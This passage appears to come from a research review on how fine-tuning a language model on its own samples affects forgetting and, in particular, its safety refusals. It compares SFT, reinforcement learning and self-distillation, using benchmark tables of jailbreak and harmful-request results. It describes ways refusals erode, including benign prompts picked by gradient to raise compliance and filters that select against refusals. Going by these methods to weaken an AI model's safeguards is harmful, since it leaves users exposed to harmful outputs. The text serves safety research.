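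A fixed teacher can correct the drift. In on-policy distillation, the student writes each response and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, the expected update is zero only when the student matches it, so training moves a drifted student back toward the original. Thinking Machines tried this on Qwen3-8B after training it on a mixture of company documents and chat replies, which had lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 83 percent, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

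### Staying close to the starting model

A model learning a new task has to make some responses more likely than before, so its updates can't all cancel out. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that on-policy training causes less forgetting because it finds a solution near the starting policy. Many tasks have several correct answers, so many policies can be fully correct, and the one the model learns depends on the training data.

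Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number below 10", and the model answers "2" with probability 0.6, "7" with 0.2 and "9", which is wrong, with 0.2. If a filter removes the wrong answers, the probability of "2" rises to 0.75 and that of "7" to 0.25. The KL divergence from this filtered policy to the original is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A teacher that always answers "7" is also always correct, but its divergence from the original is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

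The argument in *RL's Razor* has three steps:

1. Sample from the current policy and keep only the correct responses. Of all fully correct distributions, this filtered one is the closest to the current policy. For any fully correct distribution q, KL(q‖π) is the sum of two parts: −ln π(correct), which is the same for every q, and the divergence from q to the filtered policy, which is zero only when they are identical.
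2. Update the model toward the filtered distribution. When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, a reinforcement learning update points in exactly this direction.
3. Repeat from the updated policy. Under certain conditions, the process converges to the fully correct policy π with the smallest KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the starting policy.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses and an exponential family of policies that includes a fully correct one. It also assumes that each update fits the filtered distribution exactly, or with errors whose sum is finite. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge that neural network policies generally don't form an exponential family, so a real model may not reach the closest solution.

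Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also found that how far a model shifted on the new task predicted how much it forgot. They measured the shift as KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the direction in the theorem, on prompts from the new task. In their small image-recognition network, a curve based on this measure accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The theorem's direction gave an R² of 0.93, and measures of how much the weights had changed gave at most 0.58. For language models, the R² for KL(π₀‖π) was 0.71. The researchers say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older abilities.

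This account can explain why some on-policy methods still cause forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* studies teachers that are given extra context. The smallest change that reaches a given success rate raises the total probability of correct answers without changing their probabilities relative to one another. A teacher with extra context usually also changes which correct answers are more likely, so the student changes more than necessary.

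Distillation from a separate teacher gives a similar result. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares training on student-written (on-policy) and teacher-written text, with the same learning rate and direction of KL divergence. Student-written text did not consistently lead to less forgetting, and the learning rate had a much larger effect. This fits the idea that forgetting depends on the model the student is trained to match, since that is the same teacher whichever model writes the text.

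Other results fit less well. Chen and colleagues measured KL(π₀‖π) for their two smaller models, using 100 prompts from each new task. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. A straight line with that correlation accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation. These are some of their results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| New task | Method | KL divergence | Drop on other tasks |
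|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Self-SFT | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | SFT on another model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| IFEval | SFT on another model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

GRPO always had a much smaller divergence than SFT on the same task, and it caused less forgetting. But between the two kinds of SFT on MMLU, the one with the smaller divergence caused more forgetting. Divergences also aren't comparable across tasks. GRPO on Countdown had a larger divergence than SFT on IFEval, but it caused no forgetting.

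The self-SFT results also show a gap between the theorem and practice. Self-SFT trains on the initial model's correct answers, which are samples from the closest fully correct distribution. Yet across the two models and three tasks, its divergence was roughly 7 to 26 times that of GRPO. A likely reason is that the models learned the particular saved answers, at most five per prompt, rather than the distribution they were sampled from, and so did not stay near that distribution.

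*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also found mixed results in 7B and 8B models. On one data set, models with larger divergences forgot more. On another, larger divergences often went with a smaller loss of instruction following. There were only six runs for each model and data set, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

### Separating old behavior from new

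Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simulation in which each response is a point on a line. The target policy has two bell curves (Gaussian distributions), one centered at −3 for what the model already knows and one centered at 3.5 for the new task. Forgetting is the loss of overlap with the old curve.

SFT trains on samples from the new curve, and its forward KL heavily penalizes the model for giving too little probability to any part of the target. Reinforcement learning's reverse KL penalizes the model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target. One would naturally expect, then, that SFT spreads the model out and keeps some old behavior, while reinforcement learning abandons the old curve for the new one.

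Reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT when the model had only a single curve, which initially lay over the old one. Chen and colleagues trained the model until its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. By then, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and by 0.70 under reinforcement learning.

The result reversed when the model started with two curves, a larger one near the old target and a smaller one at 0.5, partway to the new target. Reinforcement learning moved the smaller curve to the new target and left the larger one almost unchanged. SFT stretched the smaller curve and shifted probability to it from the larger one, so overlap with the old target fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues think the two-curve version is closer to a real language model, which already has many distinct kinds of behavior.

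*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that SFT has this tendency in a similar two-part model. If the training data come only from the new task, the loss is lowest when the old part has no weight. The update resembles the f − p rule in that it compares the old part's current weight with the share of the training data that the old part could plausibly have produced. When the two parts are far apart, that share is almost zero, so training keeps lowering the old part's weight.

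A model's own samples help less when the new behavior is very different from anything it already does. In the simulation, the model's smaller curve started 3 units from the new target. When Chen and colleagues increased this distance to between 4 and 6 units, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

The simulation leaves open whether SFT would forget less at a different learning rate. SFT reached the new target at a rate of 0.15, 15 times the rate for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tried only one other rate for SFT, 0.01, which was too low for it to learn the new curve. At a rate in between, SFT might have learned the task with less forgetting, as real models did under gentler settings in work by Joshi and colleagues.

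A more basic limit is that the simulation has no prompts. In the simulation, old and new behavior share a single probability distribution, so more of one means less of the other. A language model has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, so learning to answer a chemistry question doesn't have to make it less likely to refuse a harmful request. If refusals disappear, it is because both distributions depend on the same weights, which the simulation doesn't represent.

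### Learning an unfamiliar way to reason

Another model's text may also harm the student by teaching it a style of reasoning it isn't good at. In 2026, researchers tested this by fine-tuning several models on other models' replies to everyday chat prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge questions, but some became much worse at math problems that need long chains of reasoning. For example, Qwen models stopped using their usual format for working through problems after training on replies from an 8B Llama model.

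Qwen models also got worse at mathematics after training on replies from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a weak teacher was not the whole explanation.

The lost ability was often easy to restore. Briefly training the damaged models on chat replies they had written before the damage usually brought back most of their performance in mathematics, even though the replies were unrelated to the test problems. Beginning a damaged model's answer with text from its original version also helped. However, after fine-tuning that changed all of the weights, Qwen recovered fully but a 70B Llama model did not. Reinforcement learning was also an unreliable remedy. Still, quick recovery suggests that the models kept much of the ability but had stopped using it well.

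These findings count against a simpler explanation, that improbable text does the damage because it produces large updates. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, only weakly predicted how much ability a student lost. Lists of three-digit numbers from another model had higher perplexity than chat replies but did much less harm. Students also lost little or no mathematical ability when they trained on replies they had written themselves under an instruction to talk like a pirate, even though those replies were off-policy.

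The improbable-text explanation may still be right in a narrower form. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes tokens where the model spreads its probability over many options from tokens where it strongly predicts something else. Both can be improbable, but training on the second kind means overturning a strong prediction. Tokens of the second kind are common in SFT data and rare in a model's own samples, and leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting in the paper's experiments. Perplexity can miss a small number of damaging tokens because it averages over all of them.

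When SFT on a model's own text does harm, the cause is probably stale samples and large updates, since the text is already in the model's own style. Unfamiliar style is most useful for explaining why training on another model's text can damage reasoning on subjects the text doesn't cover.

### Prompts that training never samples

The three accounts describe how a model changes on the prompts it trains on, or how it loses skills, but none of them implies a limit on how much it can change on other prompts.

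A small extension of the logistic example shows why. Suppose the model refuses a certain harmful request 99 percent of the time, and training on an arithmetic prompt raises a shared parameter by 0.5, which raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.79. If the parameter has no effect on refusals, the refusal rate stays at 99 percent, but if each unit of increase in the parameter lowers θ for the harmful request by 10, the rate falls to 40 percent. The KL divergence on the arithmetic prompt is about 0.024 in both cases.

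Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit that does apply to old tasks, but it depends on measurements from those tasks:

change in average score ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum response length in tokens. D is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task's prompts and the old policy's responses. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1, responses have at most 200 tokens and D is 0.0001, the average reward can change by at most 0.1. Divergence on the new task's prompts is a good substitute for D only if the two tasks are similar enough.

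Luo and colleagues tested this with models that process both images and text. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The models forgot earlier tasks as they learned later ones. A penalty for drifting on the current task's prompts didn't prevent the forgetting, and it made the new tasks harder to learn.

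Training a model on its own outputs can also change its responses to prompts outside the training data. Li and colleagues taught small models the email addresses of real people, then trained them on other text until they recalled fewer of the addresses. They had each model guess addresses, kept the guesses it assigned the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on those. Recall of the original addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. It still rose substantially when the guesses were for entirely different people and included none of the correct addresses. In one comparison, the same weight changes raised recall from 42 to 63 percent in a model that had once learned the addresses but did not help a matched model that had never seen them.

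Some evidence suggests that on-policy training also changes a model less outside the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training on a new task. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with SFT scored 0.56. This may help explain why new-task divergence predicted the loss of older skills in their experiments, a result that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls surprising. But similarity on Wikipedia paragraphs doesn't show whether a model will refuse a harmful request. Likewise, a developer who trains a model on mathematics can't tell from its divergence on mathematics prompts whether its refusals have changed.

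## Are refusals improbable in the model's own distribution?

One explanation for lost refusals is that they are improbable. A model that trains on its own samples practices whatever it produces often, so behavior that seldom appears in the samples might fade. But refusals could be improbable in four different ways:

- They could be rare across all the prompts a model receives, because few prompts call for one.
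- They could be an unlikely response to a plainly harmful request.
- They could be an unlikely response to a disguised request, such as a jailbreak.
- They could be unlikely under the pretrained model, the version that has learned to predict text but has had no chat or safety training.

A model that refuses every request for bomb-making instructions still refuses very rarely overall if almost nobody asks.

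The probability of refusing also differs from the probability of any one refusal. If a model refuses 90 percent of the time and spreads its refusals evenly over 90 wordings, each wording has a probability of only 0.01. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two by scoring a fixed set of texts under several models. The set includes each model's most common refusals, refusals from other models and harmful answers. A model has learned to refuse if all the refusals have become more likely, but it has only learned a phrase if the increase is limited to its own most common wording. The total probability of refusing matters here because safety tests count any refusal.

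### How often do models refuse?

Models almost never refuse ordinary prompts. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, collected 3,600 answers to open-ended questions from each of four commercial models. GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of the time, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused twice, o4-mini once and Gemini-3-Flash never. *SafeSteer* (2026) found no excessive refusals in four models given 805 harmless instructions, before or after safety training. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studied logs of real conversations with 15 deployed models and found that refusals were concentrated among the prompts that a moderation tool scored as risky.

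When a request is plainly harmful, refusing is usually the most likely response. In tests by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, before any further training, Qwen3 14B refused 68.9 percent of SORRY-Bench requests and Phi-4 14B refused 73.9 percent. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The models refused between 78.5 and 92.5 percent of the time.

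These averages combine requests that a model nearly always refuses with others that it refuses only some of the time. In Larsen's experiment, between 72 and 82 percent of requests received the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) all 20 times, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was least consistent on requests for copyrighted text, complying 46 percent of the time. Its responses to requests about self-harm were almost perfectly consistent.

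Refusals are often less likely when a request is disguised. Joshi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.2 on WildGuardTest before training but only 21.5 on WildJailbreak, which consists of disguised requests. Both tests include some benign prompts, so these aren't pure refusal rates. If every WildJailbreak item counts equally, a score of 21.5 means the model refused between 13 percent of the harmful prompts (if it answered every benign one) and 24 percent (if it answered none). The true rate may depend heavily on the set-up, since *Tulu 3* reports a much higher score.

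Some reasoning models refuse so rarely that ordinary sampling yields few refusals, so *ThinkSafe* (2026) adds an instruction to the prompt to get more.

### Training without harmful prompts

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, refusals are rare across prompts, so a training set sampled from the model may contain none, and training on it may cause the model to stop refusing.

Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 calls for a refusal. The probability that a random set of 10,000 prompts contains no such prompt is:

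(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

Getting this down to 5 percent takes about 30,000 prompts. Sampling more responses to each prompt doesn't help, because it adds no new prompts. A set of only arithmetic problems would contain no harmful requests, however large it was.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They argue that safety must erode in a group of AI agents that learn only from their own output. They start with the same calculation. If a type of text has probability P, the chance that N samples contain none of it is (1 − P)^N, which is at most e^(−NP). They then point out that the training loss has no term that directly maintains the probability of text missing from the samples.

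The loss has no term that directly lowers that probability either. Wang and colleagues link missing text to lost safety by assuming that when neither a type of text nor anything similar appears in the data, its expected probability shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. This assumes the decay that needs explaining. They also prove that a closed system can't gain information about human safety standards, but this doesn't mean it must lose any, since a model that never changed would also satisfy the theorem.

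Their theory also treats a model as one distribution over all text, with no prompts. It therefore can't distinguish between a harmful prompt that is absent from the training data and one that the model complied with every time, though these have different effects. Suppose the model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.01. If the request isn't in the training data, no update directly changes how the model responds to it, so rarity can protect refusals. But if the request is in the data and all 100 sampled responses comply, SFT raises the probability of complying and therefore lowers the probability of refusing.

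Reinforcement learning can avoid this effect. If all five responses to a harmful request comply, GRPO may make some compliant answers more likely than others. But the advantages add up to zero, so in the earlier one-parameter example their effects on refusing cancel out, and the model doesn't learn to refuse less.

Refusals can still change indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The coverage hypothesis predicts that training on data without refusals will tend to reduce them in this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results count against this. In early experiments, recursive self-distillation on randomly generated benign prompts didn't make their models less safe. They then used gradients to choose benign prompts whose updates would make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. On-policy training on those prompts raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from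 31 to 53 percent for Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 70 percent for Phi-4 14B.

Neither the random prompts nor the selected ones called for refusals, so a lack of refusals can't explain why only the selected ones weakened safety. The outcomes differed because the updates pushed the model in different directions. The lack of refusals may still matter somewhat, since including harmful prompts and refusals might have counteracted a push toward compliance.

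### Filters that favor compliance

Refusals can also disappear when they are common, if a filter selects against them. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.90, and that a filter discards half of the refusals and keeps every compliant answer. If the model learns to match the filtered data exactly, its refusal probability after one round is:

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82

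The probability of refusing is 0.69 after two rounds and 0.53 after three. The odds of refusing halve each round, from 9 to 1 at the start to 1.125 to 1 after the third. Refusing is still the most likely response at that point. A fourth round lowers the probability to 0.36.

This version of the hypothesis doesn't require refusals to be improbable in any sense. It predicts that the filter determines whether refusals become more or less probable. A filter that instead discarded half of the compliant answers would raise the refusal probability from 0.90 to 0.95, then to 0.97.

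A low starting probability does mean that refusals become rare after fewer losses. The filter that discards half of the refusals would reduce a probability of 0.20 to 0.11, then 0.06, then 0.03 in three rounds. At 0.03, five samples for a prompt would include no refusals about 86 percent of the time, so even a filter that favored refusals would usually have none to keep.

Whether a real filter works this way depends on what it rewards. A program that checks answers to math problems doesn't score responses to harmful requests. It may discard mistaken refusals of ordinary questions, but these are so rare that the direct effect is probably small.

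Selecting responses by what users like is riskier. Kireyev cites a 2025 analysis by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a reply's win rate from 36 to 8 percent. Suppose a developer kept only winning replies, and these rates applied to a harmful request that the model refuses 90 percent of the time. A refusal would be 0.22 times as likely as another reply to be kept. The refusal rate would fall to 67 percent after one round and 31 percent after two.

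That calculation may exaggerate the effect, because Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts that models refused and those they answered. Because sampling is random, the same model sometimes refuses a request in one conversation and answers it in another. Vicuna-13B, for example, did both when given the same request for a violent gangster's speech. Kireyev used this randomness, and adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, to estimate how a refusal affected whether the user sent another message.

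Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and data set. In seven of them, a refusal made users about 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. The other six showed no clear effect. A developer who trained on conversations that kept users engaged could therefore unintentionally select against refusals, though the strength of the effect would depend on the model and its users.

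### Sampling at a low temperature

Sampling settings can also change how common refusals are in the training data. At a temperature of 0.5, a two-way choice between refusing and complying has its odds squared. A refusal probability of 0.9 becomes 0.99 in the samples, and one of 0.3 becomes 0.16:

- 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99
- 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.16

If the model learns to match these samples and then repeats the process, the first probability rises above 0.999 and the second falls to about 0.03. Refusal becomes more likely where it was already the majority response and less likely where it was in the minority.

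This version of the hypothesis can be true only if refusals are the less likely response to particular prompts in the training data. If it is true, training on low-temperature samples should strengthen refusals of plainly harmful requests and weaken refusals of disguised ones. These changes could offset each other in an overall compliance rate, so a test would have to measure compliance separately for the two kinds of prompt.

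The prediction assumes that temperature acts on the choice between refusing and complying as a whole. In practice it acts on each token. Suppose that the reply to a disguised request starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.4, which leads to a refusal, or with "Sure", "Here" or "First" with probability 0.2 each, all of which lead to compliance. Refusing is then the minority response, but "Sorry" is the most likely first token. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability becomes:

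0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.57

Refusing has become the majority response because refusals share an opening, while compliant answers begin in different ways. Refusals can be very uniform. In a test with safe prompts, one of the models in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* used "Sorry, I can't do that." for all of its flat refusals. A model that opened its refusals in many ways and its compliant answers in only one would show the opposite effect.

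Larsen's results support only part of the simple account. Decisions were more consistent at lower temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds for 5.1 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1. The changes at temperature 0 probably come from small computing differences and errors by the judge. But compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, even though a higher temperature should make a minority response more common. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature replies may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. The experiment didn't train any models, so it can't show whether these differences would grow over repeated rounds of training.

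### Model collapse

The idea that rare behavior disappears when models train on their own output comes largely from research on model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that indiscriminate training on generated data causes lasting defects, in which the tails of the original distribution (its rare outcomes) disappear. They showed that this can happen in language models and in variational autoencoders, which are often used to generate images.

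Finite sampling alone can cause such a loss. If a rare outcome is missing from the samples by chance and the next model fits them exactly, that model gives the outcome a probability of zero and never produces it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that when this process repeats with no real data, only one outcome eventually remains.

Later work found that real data can prevent much of the damage:

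- *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes limits, which vary by task, below which synthetic data remain safe to mix in.
- *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a model's distribution stayed stable when 90 percent of the data in each round was fresh and real.
- *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding synthetic data to a growing collection, instead of replacing the real data, also gives long-run stability.

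The equivalent for refusals would be to include examples from the original safety training in every round.

Measuring only the overall frequency of a rare category can miss a loss within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained models on small pictures of clothing for six rounds, each time mixing real images with generated ones. By the end, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Similarly, refusals might become vaguer or less useful while the refusal rate stays steady.

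Model collapse, however, removes whichever outcome is rare. On a plainly harmful request that is usually compliance, so model collapse does not predict that refusals in particular will disappear. Suppose that a model refuses each of 1,000 harmful requests with probability 0.9, that the requests are independent, and that in every round the model learns to match a finite set of its own unfiltered samples exactly. Sampling errors eventually make the model either always refuse or always comply on each request. Because these errors are unbiased, the probability that it ends up always refusing a given request equals the starting probability, 0.9. The model ends up refusing about 900 of the requests every time and complying with the other 100 or so every time, so the average refusal rate is still about 90 percent.

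The same argument applies to disguised requests. If the model starts by refusing each one 20 percent of the time, it ends by always refusing about 20 percent of them. Sampling errors alone make the model more consistent on each request, but they don't lower the expected refusal rate.

Real requests aren't independent, because they share the model's weights. Random changes to those weights can reduce refusals even when the changes have no preferred direction. In the earlier logistic example, the model refuses 99 percent of the time when θ is 4.6. If unrelated training is equally likely to raise or lower θ by 3, the refusal probability becomes either 0.9995 or 0.83, for an average of about 0.92. The average drops because a probability near 1 can fall much further than it can rise. By the same arithmetic, a refusal that starts out improbable would become more likely on average, which is the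 opposite of what the low-probability hypothesis predicts.

Self-training can also erode refusals that start out highly probable. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three chat models through 500 steps of training under two algorithms in which models learn largely from their own output. The models initially refused 96 to 99 percent of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and ended at around 70 to 75 percent. A push toward compliance or a general disturbance of the weights could explain this decline. The loss of rare outcomes would have made compliance even less common, since it was rare at the start.

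### Refusals under the pretrained model

Refusals might also be fragile because they were unlikely before safety training, even if they are likely now. Later training would then weaken what safety training added, and the pretrained model's behavior would return. If this is right, the refusals whose probability safety training raised most should disappear first.

A model's own samples come from its current policy, so without filtering they contain refusals at the current rate. Training on them therefore doesn't directly return the model to its pretrained state. Any return would have to come from how safety training changed the model, for example if it mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply.

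Pretrained models sometimes comply with requests and sometimes refuse. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* collected harmful answers from pretrained models by giving them plain requests. Kireyev's logs include at least 500 refusals from Llama-13B, which had no training after pretraining. Neither result shows how much safety training raised the probability of refusing a given request.

Researchers could measure this by comparing the probabilities that a pretrained model and its safety-trained version assign to the same refusals and compliant answers. They could then train the safety-trained model on its own samples and see which refusals disappeared first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how far their models moved from the initial chat models, but did not compare them with the pretrained versions.

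The low-probability hypothesis therefore holds for ordinary prompts, which rarely call for refusals, and for disguised requests in at least some models. It usually fails for plainly harmful requests, so the loss of those refusals needs another explanation. We don't yet know how unlikely refusals were before safety training, or whether a model trained on its own samples stops refusing disguised requests sooner than plainly harmful ones.

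## When a model trains on its own samples to gain a skill, do its refusals survive?

Refusals usually weaken at least a little when a model trains on its own samples to gain a skill, even when the samples are fresh and the model's math ability barely drops. The drop in refusals ranges from less than one percentage point to about 30, depending on the model, the new task and the kind of harmful request.

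### Rewriting the training answers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested an early way of bringing training data closer to a model's own distribution. They called it self-distillation fine-tuning, but it works differently from the later method of that name by Shenfeld and colleagues. A clearer name is self-rewriting, because the model rewrites the training answers before training starts:

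1. The model receives each training question together with a reference answer, and writes its own version of the answer.
2. A simple check decides whether to keep the new version. In mathematics, for example, its final answer must match the reference. If the new version fails, the reference answer stays in the training set.
3. The model trains on the resulting set with ordinary SFT.

The data are therefore filtered and stale. They are also off-policy from the start, because the model could see a reference answer when it wrote them. But most of the text is in the model's own style.

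Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat-7B on six data sets, using the same settings for self-rewriting and for SFT on the reference answers. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. To measure safety, they gave the model harmful instructions from AdvBench and searched its replies for phrases typical of refusals. They repeated the test with a jailbreak, a string of text added to the end of each instruction. They measured general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, as the share of comparisons the model won against an older OpenAI model.

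Before training, the model gave safe replies to 99.8 percent of direct requests and 88.9 percent of those with the jailbreak, and it won 66.0 percent of the AlpacaEval comparisons. These are the scores after training, in percent:

| Training data | Direct requests, SFT | Direct requests, self-rewriting | Jailbreak, SFT | Jailbreak, self-rewriting | AlpacaEval, SFT | AlpacaEval, self-rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
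| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.1 | 87.1 | 54.8 | 65.6 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Tool use (OpenFunctions) | 98.3 | 99.2 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Code (MagiCoder) | 96.7 | 97.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 | 76.5 | 76.1 |
| General (Alpaca) | 86.5 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 86.2 | 27.6 | 65.1 |
| General (Dolly) | 81.7 | 96.4 | 26.5 | 72.7 | 22.1 | 61.6 |
| General (LIMA) | 81.4 | 94.4 | 58.1 | 78.1 | 41.3 | 59.4 |

Self-rewriting was safer than SFT in all twelve comparisons. After tool-use training with self-rewriting, the model resisted the jailbreak better than it had before. Yang and colleagues also mixed reference answers and rewritten answers in different proportions. The higher the proportion of rewritten answers, the better the model kept both its safety and its other abilities.

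The mathematics result shows that refusals can weaken while skills stay. Training on rewritten solutions raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 29.4 to 34.4 percent, compared with 31.9 for SFT. Its coding score rose from 13.4 to 14.6, and it was as helpful as before. But safe replies fell by 12.7 points on direct requests and by 23.3 on requests with the jailbreak. Self-rewriting prevented all of the damage to helpfulness but less than a third of the damage to safety.

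It isn't clear why training on mathematics did more harm than training on tool use. The model made five passes through each data set, so the number of passes can't be the whole explanation.

These results come from one small model at one learning rate, and a lower rate might have preserved more refusals under either method. The phrase search is also crude and can count a harmful reply as safe because it contains an apology.

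### Self-distillation, test by test

SDFT uses fresher data than self-rewriting, because the student writes new, unfiltered text throughout training. Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT and reported separate scores for each test, which show details lost in the averages.

The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percent, averaged over three runs. Higher is better on every test. The three starting scores in the first row are for chemistry, tool use and the bar exam.

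| Test | Before | Chemistry, SFT | Chemistry, SDFT | Tool use, SFT | Tool use, SDFT | Bar exam, SFT | Bar exam, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 33.9 / 41.2 / 49.7 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 71.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
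| Factual accuracy (TruthfulQA) | 47.9 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 42.1 | 47.0 | 39.3 | 45.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.3 | 64.2 | 57.7 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Code (MBPP and HumanEval) | 60.1 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 | 63.8 | 45.4 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 72.3 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
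| Average without the new task | 61.9 | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 59.8 | 51.9 | 56.5 |

The chemistry comparison is the cleanest because both methods used the same learning rate and batch size. The model scored 70.2 on mathematics after either method, but on WildJailbreak it lost 8.1 points with SDFT and 3.6 with SFT. It also lost more with SDFT on WildGuardTest and on instruction following. Writing its own training text did not protect the model's refusals here, although it learned slightly more chemistry with SDFT.

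The WildJailbreak losses are larger than they look. Some of the prompts are benign, so a model that answered everything would still score about 9.5 if every item counts equally. The original model scored only 12 points above that, and chemistry training cut the margin to about 4 points with SDFT and 8.5 with SFT.

After bar exam training, the model scored close to this floor with both methods, at 10.7 for SFT and 11.8 for SDFT. Joshi and colleagues give no margins of error for individual tests, so the one-point gap between the methods means little. SDFT preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability but almost none of its resistance to disguised requests.

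On WildGuardTest, which contains more direct requests, the model lost 6.3 points after bar exam training with SDFT and 12.0 with SFT. Instruction following also fell steeply under both methods, so any explanation for the loss of refusals has to allow for training weakening some skills too.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 14B version of Qwen2.5, which started with a higher WildJailbreak score of 32.8. Chemistry training lowered that score to 24.9 with SFT and 19.0 with SDFT, while the mathematics score stayed within 2 points of where it started. Bar exam training lowered the WildJailbreak score to 15.2 with SFT and 16.7 with SDFT, while the mathematics score fell from 76.2 to 56.6 with SFT but only to 72.2 with SDFT. Because the 14B model started with a higher WildJailbreak score, the 7B model's low starting score can't fully explain why SDFT did so little to preserve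 jailbreak resistance.

Joshi and colleagues chose these settings based on improvement on the new task and average retention, so a small gain on the new task could outweigh a large loss on WildJailbreak. A developer who gave refusals more weight might have chosen different settings and preserved more of the model's refusals.

Across all settings in the chemistry experiments, changes in most abilities were strongly correlated. Joshi and colleagues could check only MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest and still choose the same settings as when they checked all nine categories. Harsh training therefore tends to damage skills and safety together. The changes in refusals and mathematics differ more clearly at moderate settings, where a model has learned the new task without general damage.

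### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) concluded from a theoretical argument and experiments that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maintains safety guardrails.

The theory treats each response as following one of a finite number of paths. A path might be a particular way of reasoning about the prompt. It makes two assumptions:

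- Each path r has a fixed probability of success, g(r), and a fixed probability of being safe, s(r). Training changes only how often the model takes each path.
- Success and safety are statistically independent across the paths for a given prompt.

Suppose that training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each path by w(r) = e^(g(r)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of a safe response changes by:

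Cov(s, w) / E[w]

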